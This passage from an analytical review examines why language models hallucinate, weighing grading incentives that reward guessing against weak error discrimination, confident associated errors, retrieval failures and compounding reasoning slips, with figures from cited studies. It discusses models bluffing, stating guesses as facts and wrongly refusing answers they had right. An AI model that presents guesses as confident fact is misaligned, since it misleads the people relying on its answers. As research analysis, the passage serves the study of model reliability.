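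The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) shows that a model's discrimination can be the same on two tasks even when its calibration is much worse on one of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its own answers, the average gap between its confidence and its results was about 8 percentage points on trivia questions and 47 on logic puzzles, but its AUROC was 0.70 on both.

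### What it costs to withhold the errors

Yona and colleagues review published AUROC values and find that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. For example, GPT-4 reached at best 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which contain the facts most like the obscure ones that concern Yona and colleagues. The review is brief, and the models in it are no longer new.

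Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to estimate the loss these values imply. They drew confidence scores from a curve weighted towards high values for right answers and one weighted towards low values for wrong answers. The two curves overlap widely, to imitate confidence profiles that other researchers had measured. They then relabelled the scores so that calibration was nearly perfect, which left the overlap as the only source of difficulty. The resulting scores had an AUROC of 0.71.

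If this simulated model declines its least confident answers first, it has to discard 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Yona and colleagues call this loss the "utility tax". At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, far above any value they found for questions that depend on knowledge.

The error rate in these figures is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions, including those the model declines. On 100 questions, the simulated model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. After the cut, it gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and declines the other 59 questions, so 12% of the answers it gives are still wrong. Many people would expect a 5% error rate to mean that 5% of the answers given are wrong. By that definition, the same two curves imply that reaching 5% would lose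 about 97% of the right answers.

That figure is so extreme partly because of the curves used in the simulation, since it depends on how many errors have the very highest confidence. No language model answered questions in the simulation, and AUROC alone does not determine how many right answers are lost. A model that recognised 42% of its errors with certainty and could not tell the rest from its right answers would also have an AUROC of 0.71 (0.42 plus half of 0.58). It could cut its error rate from 25% to 14.5% without losing any right answers, while the simulated model would lose about 15% of them. To reach 5%, it would lose about two thirds of its right answers, which is worse than in the simulation. Yona and colleagues accept that AUROC does not show such differences, and recommend publishing the whole curve of errors against right answers.

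For evidence from real models, Yona and colleagues use *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA questions. Models had to answer without tools; with tools, their scores were nearly perfect. Yona and colleagues plot each model's accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) against its attempted accuracy (right answers as a share of the questions it tried). Most models rarely decline to answer and make many errors. The more cautious models avoid errors by declining often, but they also lose right answers. No model comes close to combining high coverage with few errors.

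The empty corner is weaker evidence of poor discrimination than it looks. A model that answered 40% of the questions correctly and abstained on the rest would have an accuracy of 40% and an attempted accuracy of 100%. It would still fall outside that corner, because reaching it requires answering nearly every question correctly. The plot also compares different models, and those that abstain more may have learned fewer facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest accuracy and the highest attempted accuracy in the original results, so models can differ on both at once. This fits the view that most progress comes from models learning more facts.

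The SimpleQA results for the two OpenAI models compared earlier suggest that a model can cut its errors while losing a smaller share of its right answers than the simulated model would. The newer model made about a third as many errors as the older one and gave only about 8% fewer right answers. The simulated model would lose about 35% of its right answers to cut its errors by the same proportion. But if the newer model knew more to begin with, it gave up more right answers than the comparison suggests.

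Yona and colleagues doubt that a better way of reading a model's confidence would close the gap. They point out that truth probes often fail on new subjects and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to confess reported deliberate safety violations but not hallucinations. They infer that a model can't learn to report errors it does not represent internally.

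### How much different measures of confidence pick up

There is good evidence that a model's confidence helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their P(True) method sampled an answer, showed it to the model, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. However, models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. This makes sense, since a model that could readily recognise a mistake would have been less likely to make it.

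Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict success from the question alone. They had the model attempt each trivia question 30 times, then trained it to estimate what share of those attempts would be right. On new trivia questions, its estimates separated those it usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. The estimates depended on more than familiar names. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the estimate was 18%, and it rose to 78% when the researchers supplied an encyclopedia article about the one in Idaho.

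The training carried over unevenly to other tasks. A model trained on trivia alone had an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic, but only 0.69 for writing short programs, 0.62 for school maths problems and 0.61 for completing stories. Kadavath and colleagues also found that a model predicted its own successes only slightly better than those of another, equally capable model, so much of what it learned may have been how hard questions are in general.

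One of their results suggests that post-training doesn't necessarily destroy this information. A model trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences looked badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but flattening all of its probabilities by the same factor largely repaired its calibration. This would not have worked if the training had scrambled the probabilities.

A later method compares a model's answers with one another. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put the same question to a model ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In its simplest form, the measure is the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group:

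semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If they split six to four, it is about 0.67, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3. High entropy is a warning that the answer depends on chance. Over 30 combinations of task and model, the average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. The models were early ones, including Llama 2. Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't catch an error that a model repeats every time, such as a misconception from its training text. Yona and colleagues also cite the 0.79 figure for their side, and it supports both sides. A model's uncertainty clearly gives some indication of when it is wrong, but a system that relied on it to remove nearly all errors would withhold many right answers.

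Newer models have not clearly escaped this range when researchers simply ask them how sure they are. Kale asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence both before and after they answered, with these AUROC values:

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
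| Logic puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The estimates have margins of error of about 0.05, and nearly twice that for Claude on mathematics. Discrimination after answering was weakest on trivia for GPT-5.4 and no better than 0.70 there for Claude. This counts against the guessing explanation, because its main examples are questions of that kind. The values before answering also matter, because in the open models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the opening word nearly always determined whether the model answered or declined. Such a model, if it does no reasoning first, has to rely on what it can tell from the question. Kale also found that confidence became much less reliable on questions about local news in Marathi, a language of western India, although translating the standard questions into Marathi had made little difference. This suggests that confidence is least reliable on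 the subjects a model knows least about.

But asking a model how sure it is may be a poor way to measure what it can tell about its own errors. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that small open models state their maximum confidence for nearly every answer, with AUROC values between 0.53 and 0.68. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in models of this size, probes of the internal activations reach 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions where stated confidence is near chance. A model can therefore hold information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. No method of asking is reliably better than another, either. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about tables, Gemini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.81, while P(True) had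 only 0.51. A low score from a single method is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks this information.

Models that write a reasoning chain before answering show some improvement. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple choice. Confidence stated after a single attempt had an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other technical subjects and about 0.69 in the humanities. They then had the models attempt each question eight times and averaged two numbers, the share of attempts that agreed with the most common answer and the mean confidence stated in those attempts. This raised AUROC to 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77, and two attempts were enough to get most of the gain.

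The result for mathematics is above the range in Yona and colleagues' review. In the humanities, which depend more on remembered facts, the average for the combined measure stayed within that range, although history reached only 0.72 and law fell below the range at 0.68. Repeated attempts also take a lot of compute, because each one requires a full reasoning chain, and a model writing a single reply has no access to the other replies it might have written. A developer could use the measure to filter a model's answers, but it does not show that the model had the same information when it chose to answer.

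Other work on reasoning models is less encouraging. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The models' stated confidence clustered at a few high values even when they were wrong. Rewarding one of the models for calibration reduced its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. Adding a fine-tuning stage beforehand improved both. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also reports a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration among methods for estimating confidence. Asking models to state their confidence gave poor results in that study.

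### How the grading rule and weak discrimination combine

The best reply for the guessing explanation is that how often a model answers does not depend only on how poorly its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Poor separation determines how many right answers are lost in avoiding errors, while the grading rule affects how many a developer is willing to lose. Under binary grading, the developer has no reason to give up any right answers to avoid errors.

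Kalai and colleagues illustrate this point with two imaginary models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure, and it scores higher under binary grading. They intend the comparison to show the fault in the grading, but the result also depends on weak discrimination. Model B scores higher only because some of its guesses are right. If Model A could identify which of its own guesses would be right, it could give those and decline the rest, and the two models would tie, because binary grading scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

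The curves in Yona and colleagues' simulation make it possible to estimate how the two factors combine. The following table shows what happens over 100 questions if the simulated model answers whenever its confidence is above the target. (These figures come from the formulas for the two curves and differ slightly from the simulation. For a 5% error rate the formulas give a loss of 54% of right answers instead of 52%.)

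| Scoring rule | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Score | Score for answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 75.0 | 25.0 | 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Target 0.5 | 72.3 | 20.0 | 7.7 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Target 0.75 | 52.7 | 9.9 | 37.4 | 23.0 | 0 |
| Target 0.9 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 90.9 | 2.1 | −150.0 |

At a target of 0.75, the model avoids 15 of its 25 errors and gives up 22 of its 75 right answers. That is a large loss, but the model scores 23 points instead of the 0 it would have scored by answering every question. An AUROC of 0.71 is therefore enough for a model to gain by abstaining when errors are penalized. At a target of 0.9, the model answers almost nothing, which is the outcome Yona and colleagues warn about. Their objection is more serious the stricter the standard one wants models to meet.

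If this reply is right, the training claim survives, because a change in scoring would still change how often the model should guess. But incentives are then only part of the cause. Binary grading accounts for 15 of the simulated model's 25 errors if the alternative is a confidence target of 0.75, and for 5 if the target is 0.5. The model would make the remaining errors even under a rule that rewarded it for admitting doubt, because its confidence in those answers is above the target. Kalai and colleagues could fairly answer that such a target openly allows some errors, but only more knowledge or better discrimination would remove those errors without losing more right answers.

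Yona and colleagues also appeal to incentives, saying that developers are often unwilling to give up so many right answers. On their account, though, this reluctance need not come from benchmarks. A company whose customers want answers has the same reason to let its models guess, so changing the leaderboards might achieve less than Kalai and colleagues hope. Measures already in use rank models differently. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that on questions answered from memory, OpenAI's o3 has higher accuracy than GPT-5, at 57.0%, while GPT-5 has higher attempted accuracy, at 64.3%, because it declines more often. Developers could already choose to compete on attempted accuracy.

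This gives less support to the decision claim. A student who bluffs has little confidence in the answer. In the simulated model, only a fifth of the errors have a confidence below 50%. The model rates the rest as more likely right than wrong, so it would be odd to call them bluffs. But if the same two curves applied to questions that the model got right only 25% of the time, a calibrated confidence would be below 50% for about 97% of its errors. Strangers' birthdays and most SimpleQA questions are hard in this way. The analogy with exam students therefore fits the examples that Kalai and colleagues chose much better than it fits questions that a model usually gets right.

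### Answering with a hedge

Yona and colleagues propose that models express their uncertainty instead of abstaining. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. If a model is 60% confident in each of a set of answers, avoiding every error would mean withholding the whole set, including the 60% that are right. The model could instead give all the answers and mark them as uncertain.

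The hedge must follow the model's confidence in the particular answer, which they call faithful uncertainty. They measure a model's internal confidence in a claim by asking the question repeatedly and counting the share of replies that do not contradict the claim. They then estimate how likely a reader would think the claim from its wording alone, which they call its decisiveness. Averaged over the claims in a reply, the measure is

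faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Suppose a model gives the same date in six out of ten attempts and contradicts it in the other four. If it states the date in a way that a reader takes as certain, faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If it adds a hedge that a reader would interpret as 60% confidence, faithfulness is 1. On a version of the measure that gives every level of confidence equal weight, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. A score of 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

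They argue that this goal is achievable because a model's words need only match its internal state, which doesn't require the model to know which answers are true. There is some evidence that models can learn to state their confidence more informatively. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), 24% of the answers a model gave with at least 70% confidence were right before training, and 78% were right afterwards.

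But hedging doesn't fix weak discrimination, because a reader who receives ten answers marked as 60% likely still can't tell which four are wrong. It lets the reader decide whether to rely on each answer, and the reader may be better placed than the model to do so. A reader can look an answer up, and usually knows how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot this. Hedging therefore has an advantage over abstention, at least where a person reads the answer before anything depends on it. It doesn't help with errors in which the model has high internal confidence, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes".

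The proposal also exposes a gap in the guessing explanation, which can't fully explain why models state their guesses as facts. Binary grading discourages vague answers, since "sometime in autumn" earns nothing when the question asks for a date, but it doesn't obviously discourage hedging a specific answer. If the grader checks only whether the date is right, "30 September, but I'm not sure" earns the same point as the bare date, so a test-taker could admit to every guess without losing points. Yona and colleagues suggest that models may also sound certain because base models learn from authoritative text that seldom expresses doubt, and because post-training then makes them more confident still.

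## Errors made with high confidence

A guess implies doubt, so "guessing" is the wrong word when a model gives a false answer as confidently as it gives true ones. A rule of answering only when confident will not prevent such errors, which Yona and colleagues call honest mistakes. How strongly they count against the guessing explanation depends on how common they are and what causes them.

### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

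A model may be sure of a wrong answer because it never learned the right one. To exclude such cases, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that the same model could answer. They tested open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. An error had to meet three conditions:

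1. The model has the knowledge. After seeing three worked examples, it answers the question correctly six times out of six, once by always choosing the likeliest next token and five times with some randomness.
2. The model gets the same question wrong under a different prompt. One prompt is a child's request for help with a school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test.
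3. The model is confident in the wrong answer. The researchers used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the lead of that token over the next likeliest one, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers agree in meaning.

For each measure, the cut-off for "confident" was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it. The same questions tended to produce confident errors under both prompts, so these errors are not just noise. For the chat version of Mistral on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors.

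The cut-off for "confident" is relative, and in the paper's examples three base models gave wrong answers with first-token probabilities of only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49, although their repeated answers hardly varied in meaning. Some of the examples are not clearly errors. One model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space* where the answer key had June Lockhart, but both actresses played the part, in different versions of the series. A clearer example of a confident error comes from the chat version of Mistral, which said with a probability of 0.99 that J.K. Rowling published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*.

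*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by an overlapping team, used more natural prompts and tested whether the models really had the knowledge. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's activations on right answers and on errors, then added a multiple of this difference while the model answered. If a model has the right answer stored, this should sometimes lead it to give that answer. The method corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions that the models could answer, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions they had never got right. Most errors of both kinds remained, but the gap suggests that the models had the relevant knowledge for the first group and lacked it for the second.

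Of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, 9% to 43% were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. A model's output therefore usually shows some doubt when it makes this kind of error.

Confident errors of this kind are also a small part of the total. The base version of Mistral always answered 31% of the Natural Questions correctly and never answered 64% correctly. Under everyday prompts, it gave wrong answers to about 9% of the questions it could answer, and at most 42% of those errors were highly certain. That is at most about 1.2% of all the questions, compared with the 64% it never answered correctly. However, the study did not measure confidence on that 64%, and some of those answers may have been just as confident.

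The Alice and Bob prompt also encourages the model to guess, saying it is "better to guss then to not answer at all" (the misspellings are deliberate) because trying can earn partial points. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared it with everyday prompts, prompts that demand accuracy, and prompts written in the voice of a character, such as a hesitant student. The table gives the share of questions a base model could answer but got wrong.

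| Model and questions | Everyday | Accuracy demanded | Character | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% |

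Errors were more common under the Alice and Bob prompt than under everyday prompts in every row. But that prompt also casts the model as the weaker student and contains typing errors, and the character prompts, which offer no reward for guessing, led to almost as many errors on Natural Questions. Prompts that demanded accuracy did not help. Under one of them, Mistral placed the Java Trench in the Pacific, though it had earlier placed it correctly in the Indian Ocean. A reward stated in a prompt differs from a reward in training, so these results are only weak evidence about whether training teaches models to guess. They do show that models make these errors even when the prompt does not invite a guess.

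### Associations that pass for facts

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that many confident errors arise when a model learns that two things go together and then uses the association where it doesn't hold. For example, a model could wrongly name Rowling as the publisher of the Harry Potter books because few names occur more often next to them.

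Their example is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The right answer is Honolulu, but the training text mentions Obama and Chicago together so often that a model may answer Chicago. Compare "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", to which a model may answer Portland. It has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, so it names a plausible American city, and her name has little to do with which one. (The paper also gives a supposedly true statement that relies on the first association, that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught there and studied elsewhere, which shows how easily an association passes for a fact.)

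Earlier research described how a transformer recalls a fact in three steps. The early layers add information about the subject to the tokens of its name. In the middle layers, attention, which moves information between positions in a text, carries this information to the last position, where the model generates the next token. The later layers then select the attribute requested in the prompt. Cheang and colleagues propose that the Chicago error goes through the same three steps as a correct answer. If they are right, the activations show that the model is recalling something about Obama, but not whether it is true.

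To test this, they gave two open models 12,293 prompts made from a database of facts. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how far the model's predictions changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated.

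The researchers then tried to detect each kind of error, using several signals. Three of them rely on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, in this case truth, from a model's activations. The scores are AUROC values for separating the errors from correct answers:

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
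| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probability a model gives its answer is no better than chance at detecting associated errors, but every signal works well for errors like Portland. When a model has no relevant information, its probability spreads over many possible answers, which is what doubt would look like in a language model.

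Part of this result comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend heavily on the subject's name, so information should flow strongly from the name when a model makes them. Cheang and colleagues concede this for attention, but point out that the models' activations at the name and at the last position, which they did not use for sorting, are also similar for associated errors and correct answers. They also counted an error as associated only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer does, so milder cases of the same problem probably ended up among the unassociated errors.

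A refusal experiment by Cheang and colleagues bears more directly on the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose. They fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 prompts it got right. On new prompts, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. The latter rate was about the same as the 29.5% it wrongly refused among prompts it had answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate only to 33%.

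The Chicago error is a serious problem for the decision claim. The model is about as confident in it as in a correct answer, so the error is neither a bluff nor a calculated risk. It is a stronger objection than the error about Karpathy's paper, where the model recognised a name but lacked the fact, because in an associated error the model retrieves something that it treats as the fact.

### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

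In other cases the model has stored the right answer but fails to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected more than 4 million answers from 13 models.

Their test for storage imitates the conditions under which a model probably learned the fact. The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, then has to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counts as stored if the model gives the right answer more than half the time on either task. For the fact to count as known, the model must answer four questions without the surrounding text, getting each right more than half the time. Two questions follow the direction of the original sentence and two reverse it. For example, one direction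 asks where Oasis played their first gig, and the other asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without a reasoning chain. With a reasoning chain, they failed to recall 11% or 12%. Recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and an even larger share of the errors of stronger models.

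Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it could directly recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts and only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Nearly all the models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, although the models did equally well on both when they could choose from a list. With a reasoning chain, models recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not stored.

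The two tests are not equally strict. A fact counts as stored with one success out of two, but counts as known only with four out of four. This widens the gap between what is stored and what is known, and a hundred words of context may also help a model infer an answer it never memorised. Still, the gap is probably too large to come only from the definitions. The effect of a reasoning chain also suggests this, since the questions do not require multi-step reasoning.

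Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each, and examined the failures, in which the right answer's first token was not the model's top prediction. They tried to decode that token from the middle layers, and counted it as readable if it scored higher than up to eight other answers to questions of the same type. Depending on the model, the token was readable in 23% to 42% of failures with one decoding method, 33% to 43% with a second, and 27% to 31% with a third. With a control probe trained on random labels, the rate was 10% to 15%. All three methods could read the token in only 10% to 16% of failures, so it is fairly uncertain which failures belong in the readable group.

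What the model writes first depends on how far the right token is ahead of its strongest rival:

selection margin = score of the right first token − score of the strongest other token

In a failure, the margin is negative or zero. Ruscio and Thompson raised the internal support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successes, and that token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures. This result is limited because the researchers had to know the answer to apply the change, and the change worked no better on the readable failures than on the others. Only 31% to 38% of the full answers were then correct, since wrong tokens often follow a right first token.

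A more telling experiment of theirs used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, for example with "Q:" in place of "Question:". When the researchers copied activations from the successful version into the failing one at a late layer, the model ranked the right token first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when they copied from a success on a different question. The figures are rough because there were only 18 to 45 pairs per model, but the failing version evidently lacked something specific to the fact being asked about, which the same model had produced under a slightly different prompt.

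The comparison with a student who guesses because a blank earns nothing fits poorly when a model has stored the right answer but confidently gives a wrong one. Binary grading awards a point for the right answer, so the model gains nothing by giving a wrong one. The reward for guessing can explain why a model answers when retrieval fails, but not why retrieval fails. The singleton argument doesn't apply either, at least not directly, because it concerns facts missing from the training text.

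On the other hand, a failed retrieval can still end in a guess. A student who once learned a date and can't recall it may well bluff. This comparison applies to models only if they are uncertain when retrieval fails. Both papers show that the models contained the knowledge, but neither measures the models' confidence in their wrong answers.

### What truth probes can detect

The strongest evidence against Cheang and colleagues comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024). They trained probes on four open models across ten datasets and found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier work had mostly looked at the end of the prompt or the end of the reply. On TriviaQA, a probe at the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.85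 for the chat version of Mistral and 0.83 for that of Llama 3, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best measure of output confidence. On a set of mathematics questions, the probes scored 0.92 and 0.95.

Orgad and colleagues also used these probes to choose between answers, sampling 30 for each question and keeping the one that the probe rated most likely to be right. This raised accuracy only slightly where Mistral already tended to be right, but by as much as 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which it showed no preference for the right answer. In one such group, the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. So a model may repeatedly give a wrong answer even when its activations indicate the right one. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the cause may be pretraining, which rewards likely text rather than true text. Exam scoring would not reward such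 errors, since the right answer would have scored more.

Probes trained to detect truth on one task mostly don't work on others, though they should if a network represented truth as a single property in one place. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their datasets and tested them on the rest, the probes rarely did better than simple output confidence. They did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals and no universal one. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that probes trained under one kind of prompt worked nearly as well under others, but with the same model and the same sort of question.

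The disagreement with Cheang and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because an average over all errors can hide a group that a probe mostly misses. The best probe for LLaMA has an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones. If 16% of the errors are associated, its overall AUROC is 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.89, which looks excellent. Orgad and colleagues' own results show a similar weakness in probes trained to predict how a model would err over 30 attempts. The probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that would produce more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that would produce the same wrong answer at least half the time.

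Even so, a model that shows no doubt in its output may still have some internally. In *HACK*, methods that rely on output confidence were much worse at detecting highly certain errors than errors in general, while probes were only slightly worse. A probe trained with extra examples of highly certain errors improved on existing methods by a further 1% to 5%. Some of these errors therefore leave an internal trace that the model's output probabilities do not show.

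Such a trace may appear too late to be useful. On TriviaQA, the best probe of Mistral had an AUROC of 0.76 before the model began its reply, and reached 0.85 only after the model had written the answer. A model that commits itself with its first token, like those Nguyen and colleagues studied, can use only the weaker signal, unless it drafts an answer first and can then withdraw it.

### How much is left to guessing

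Kalai and colleagues have a good reply to much of this, because their account of pretraining lists false training data, poor models and unusual prompts as causes of error separate from missing facts. A falsehood that the model learned from its training text is an example of the first. The Chicago error seems to be an example of the second, since a better model would distinguish where people are born from where they live. The errors under odd prompts seem to fit the third, although some of those prompts were quite ordinary. The theorem about pretraining covers all of these.

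But the more errors this defence attributes to other causes, the fewer the reward for guessing explains, and the less a change in scoring can be expected to achieve. Cheang and colleagues' figures give an idea of how common each kind of error is. They divided subjects by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. For the most viewed subjects, LLaMA answered 52% of prompts correctly, made associated errors on 14% and made unassociated errors on 34%. For the least viewed, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%.

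If a model answers 100 prompts about popular subjects at a confidence target of 0.75, each error loses 3 points, and its 52 correct answers and 48 errors score 52 − 48 × 3 = −92. If it learned to decline exactly the 34 prompts on which it would make an unassociated error, but couldn't distinguish its associated errors from its correct answers, it would score 52 − 14 × 3 = 10. Declining everything would score 0, so the model should keep making the 14 associated errors. At a target of 0.9, each error loses 9 points and the same answers would score 52 − 14 × 9 = −74, so the model should decline everything, losing all 52 correct answers to avoid 14 errors.

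On these figures, better scoring could remove at most 34 of 48 errors (about 71%) about popular subjects without losing correct answers. It could remove almost all errors about the least popular subjects, and about 84% over the whole set. These are upper limits, because real training separates the two groups much less cleanly, as the refusal experiment showed. A model that has doubts when it errs also did not necessarily answer because scoring rewards answers. The prompts in this study were unfinished sentences, which make a model likely to name a city whatever its developers rewarded. The figures also come from a small model that had never learned most of the facts. In models like GPT-5, which have stored nearly all the facts in such a test, the share of errors that better scoring could remove depends on how confident the models are when retrieval fails.

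The training claim may still help explain the confident errors. Binary grading penalises a confident error no more than a hesitant one, so it does not push a model to become less confident. About 20% of the errors that Mistral made despite knowing the answer had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version and at least 0.9 in the chat version. Post-training seems to have made the model more confident in its errors, as one would expect if the training claim were true. But Simhi and colleagues compared finished models, and many things besides the scoring of answers change between a base model and its chat version.

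## Errors that arise inside a chain of reasoning

Many models now write a long reasoning chain before they answer, and the chain can lead to a falsehood even if the model has good reason for confidence at every step. This can happen in at least four ways:

- A slip in one step. The model adds two numbers wrongly, and the rest of the chain follows correctly from the wrong sum.
- A false premise carried forward. The model commits itself to a false claim early on, then produces further false claims that fit it.
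- An invented fact that fills a gap. In one test, a problem about buying an appliance lacked a figure needed for the answer, and the model made up a handling charge of $9.99.
- An unsupported final answer. The chain does not settle the question, and may even note that information is missing, but the model answers anyway.

Only the unsupported final answer looks much like a student's bluff. The model has grounds for doubt and could decline, but binary grading favors an attempt. That grading does not reward a wrong addition, because the right sum would have earned the point. The invented handling charge is a borderline case. The model could have said that a figure was missing, but once the charge is in the chain, the model uses it in later steps as if it had been given.

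### How small errors add up

Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps, that each has a 99% chance of being right regardless of the others, and that a single slip spoils the answer. The chance that the whole chain is right is then

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

No step falls below a confidence target of 0.9, but the answer does. At that target an error loses 9 points, so answering earns about 0.82 − 0.18 × 9 = −0.8 points on average, and the model should decline. Longer chains need far more reliable steps:

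| Steps in the chain | Chain correct, at 99% per step | Chain correct, at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues set their target for the whole answer, so this arithmetic doesn't rule out their proposal in principle. But the model would have to estimate the chance that every step in the chain was correct. If it went by its confidence in the last few steps, it would answer too often. This difficulty may be one reason why repeated attempts helped Del and colleagues so much in mathematics. Independent slips rarely lead to the same wrong number, so disagreement between attempts is a sign of error.

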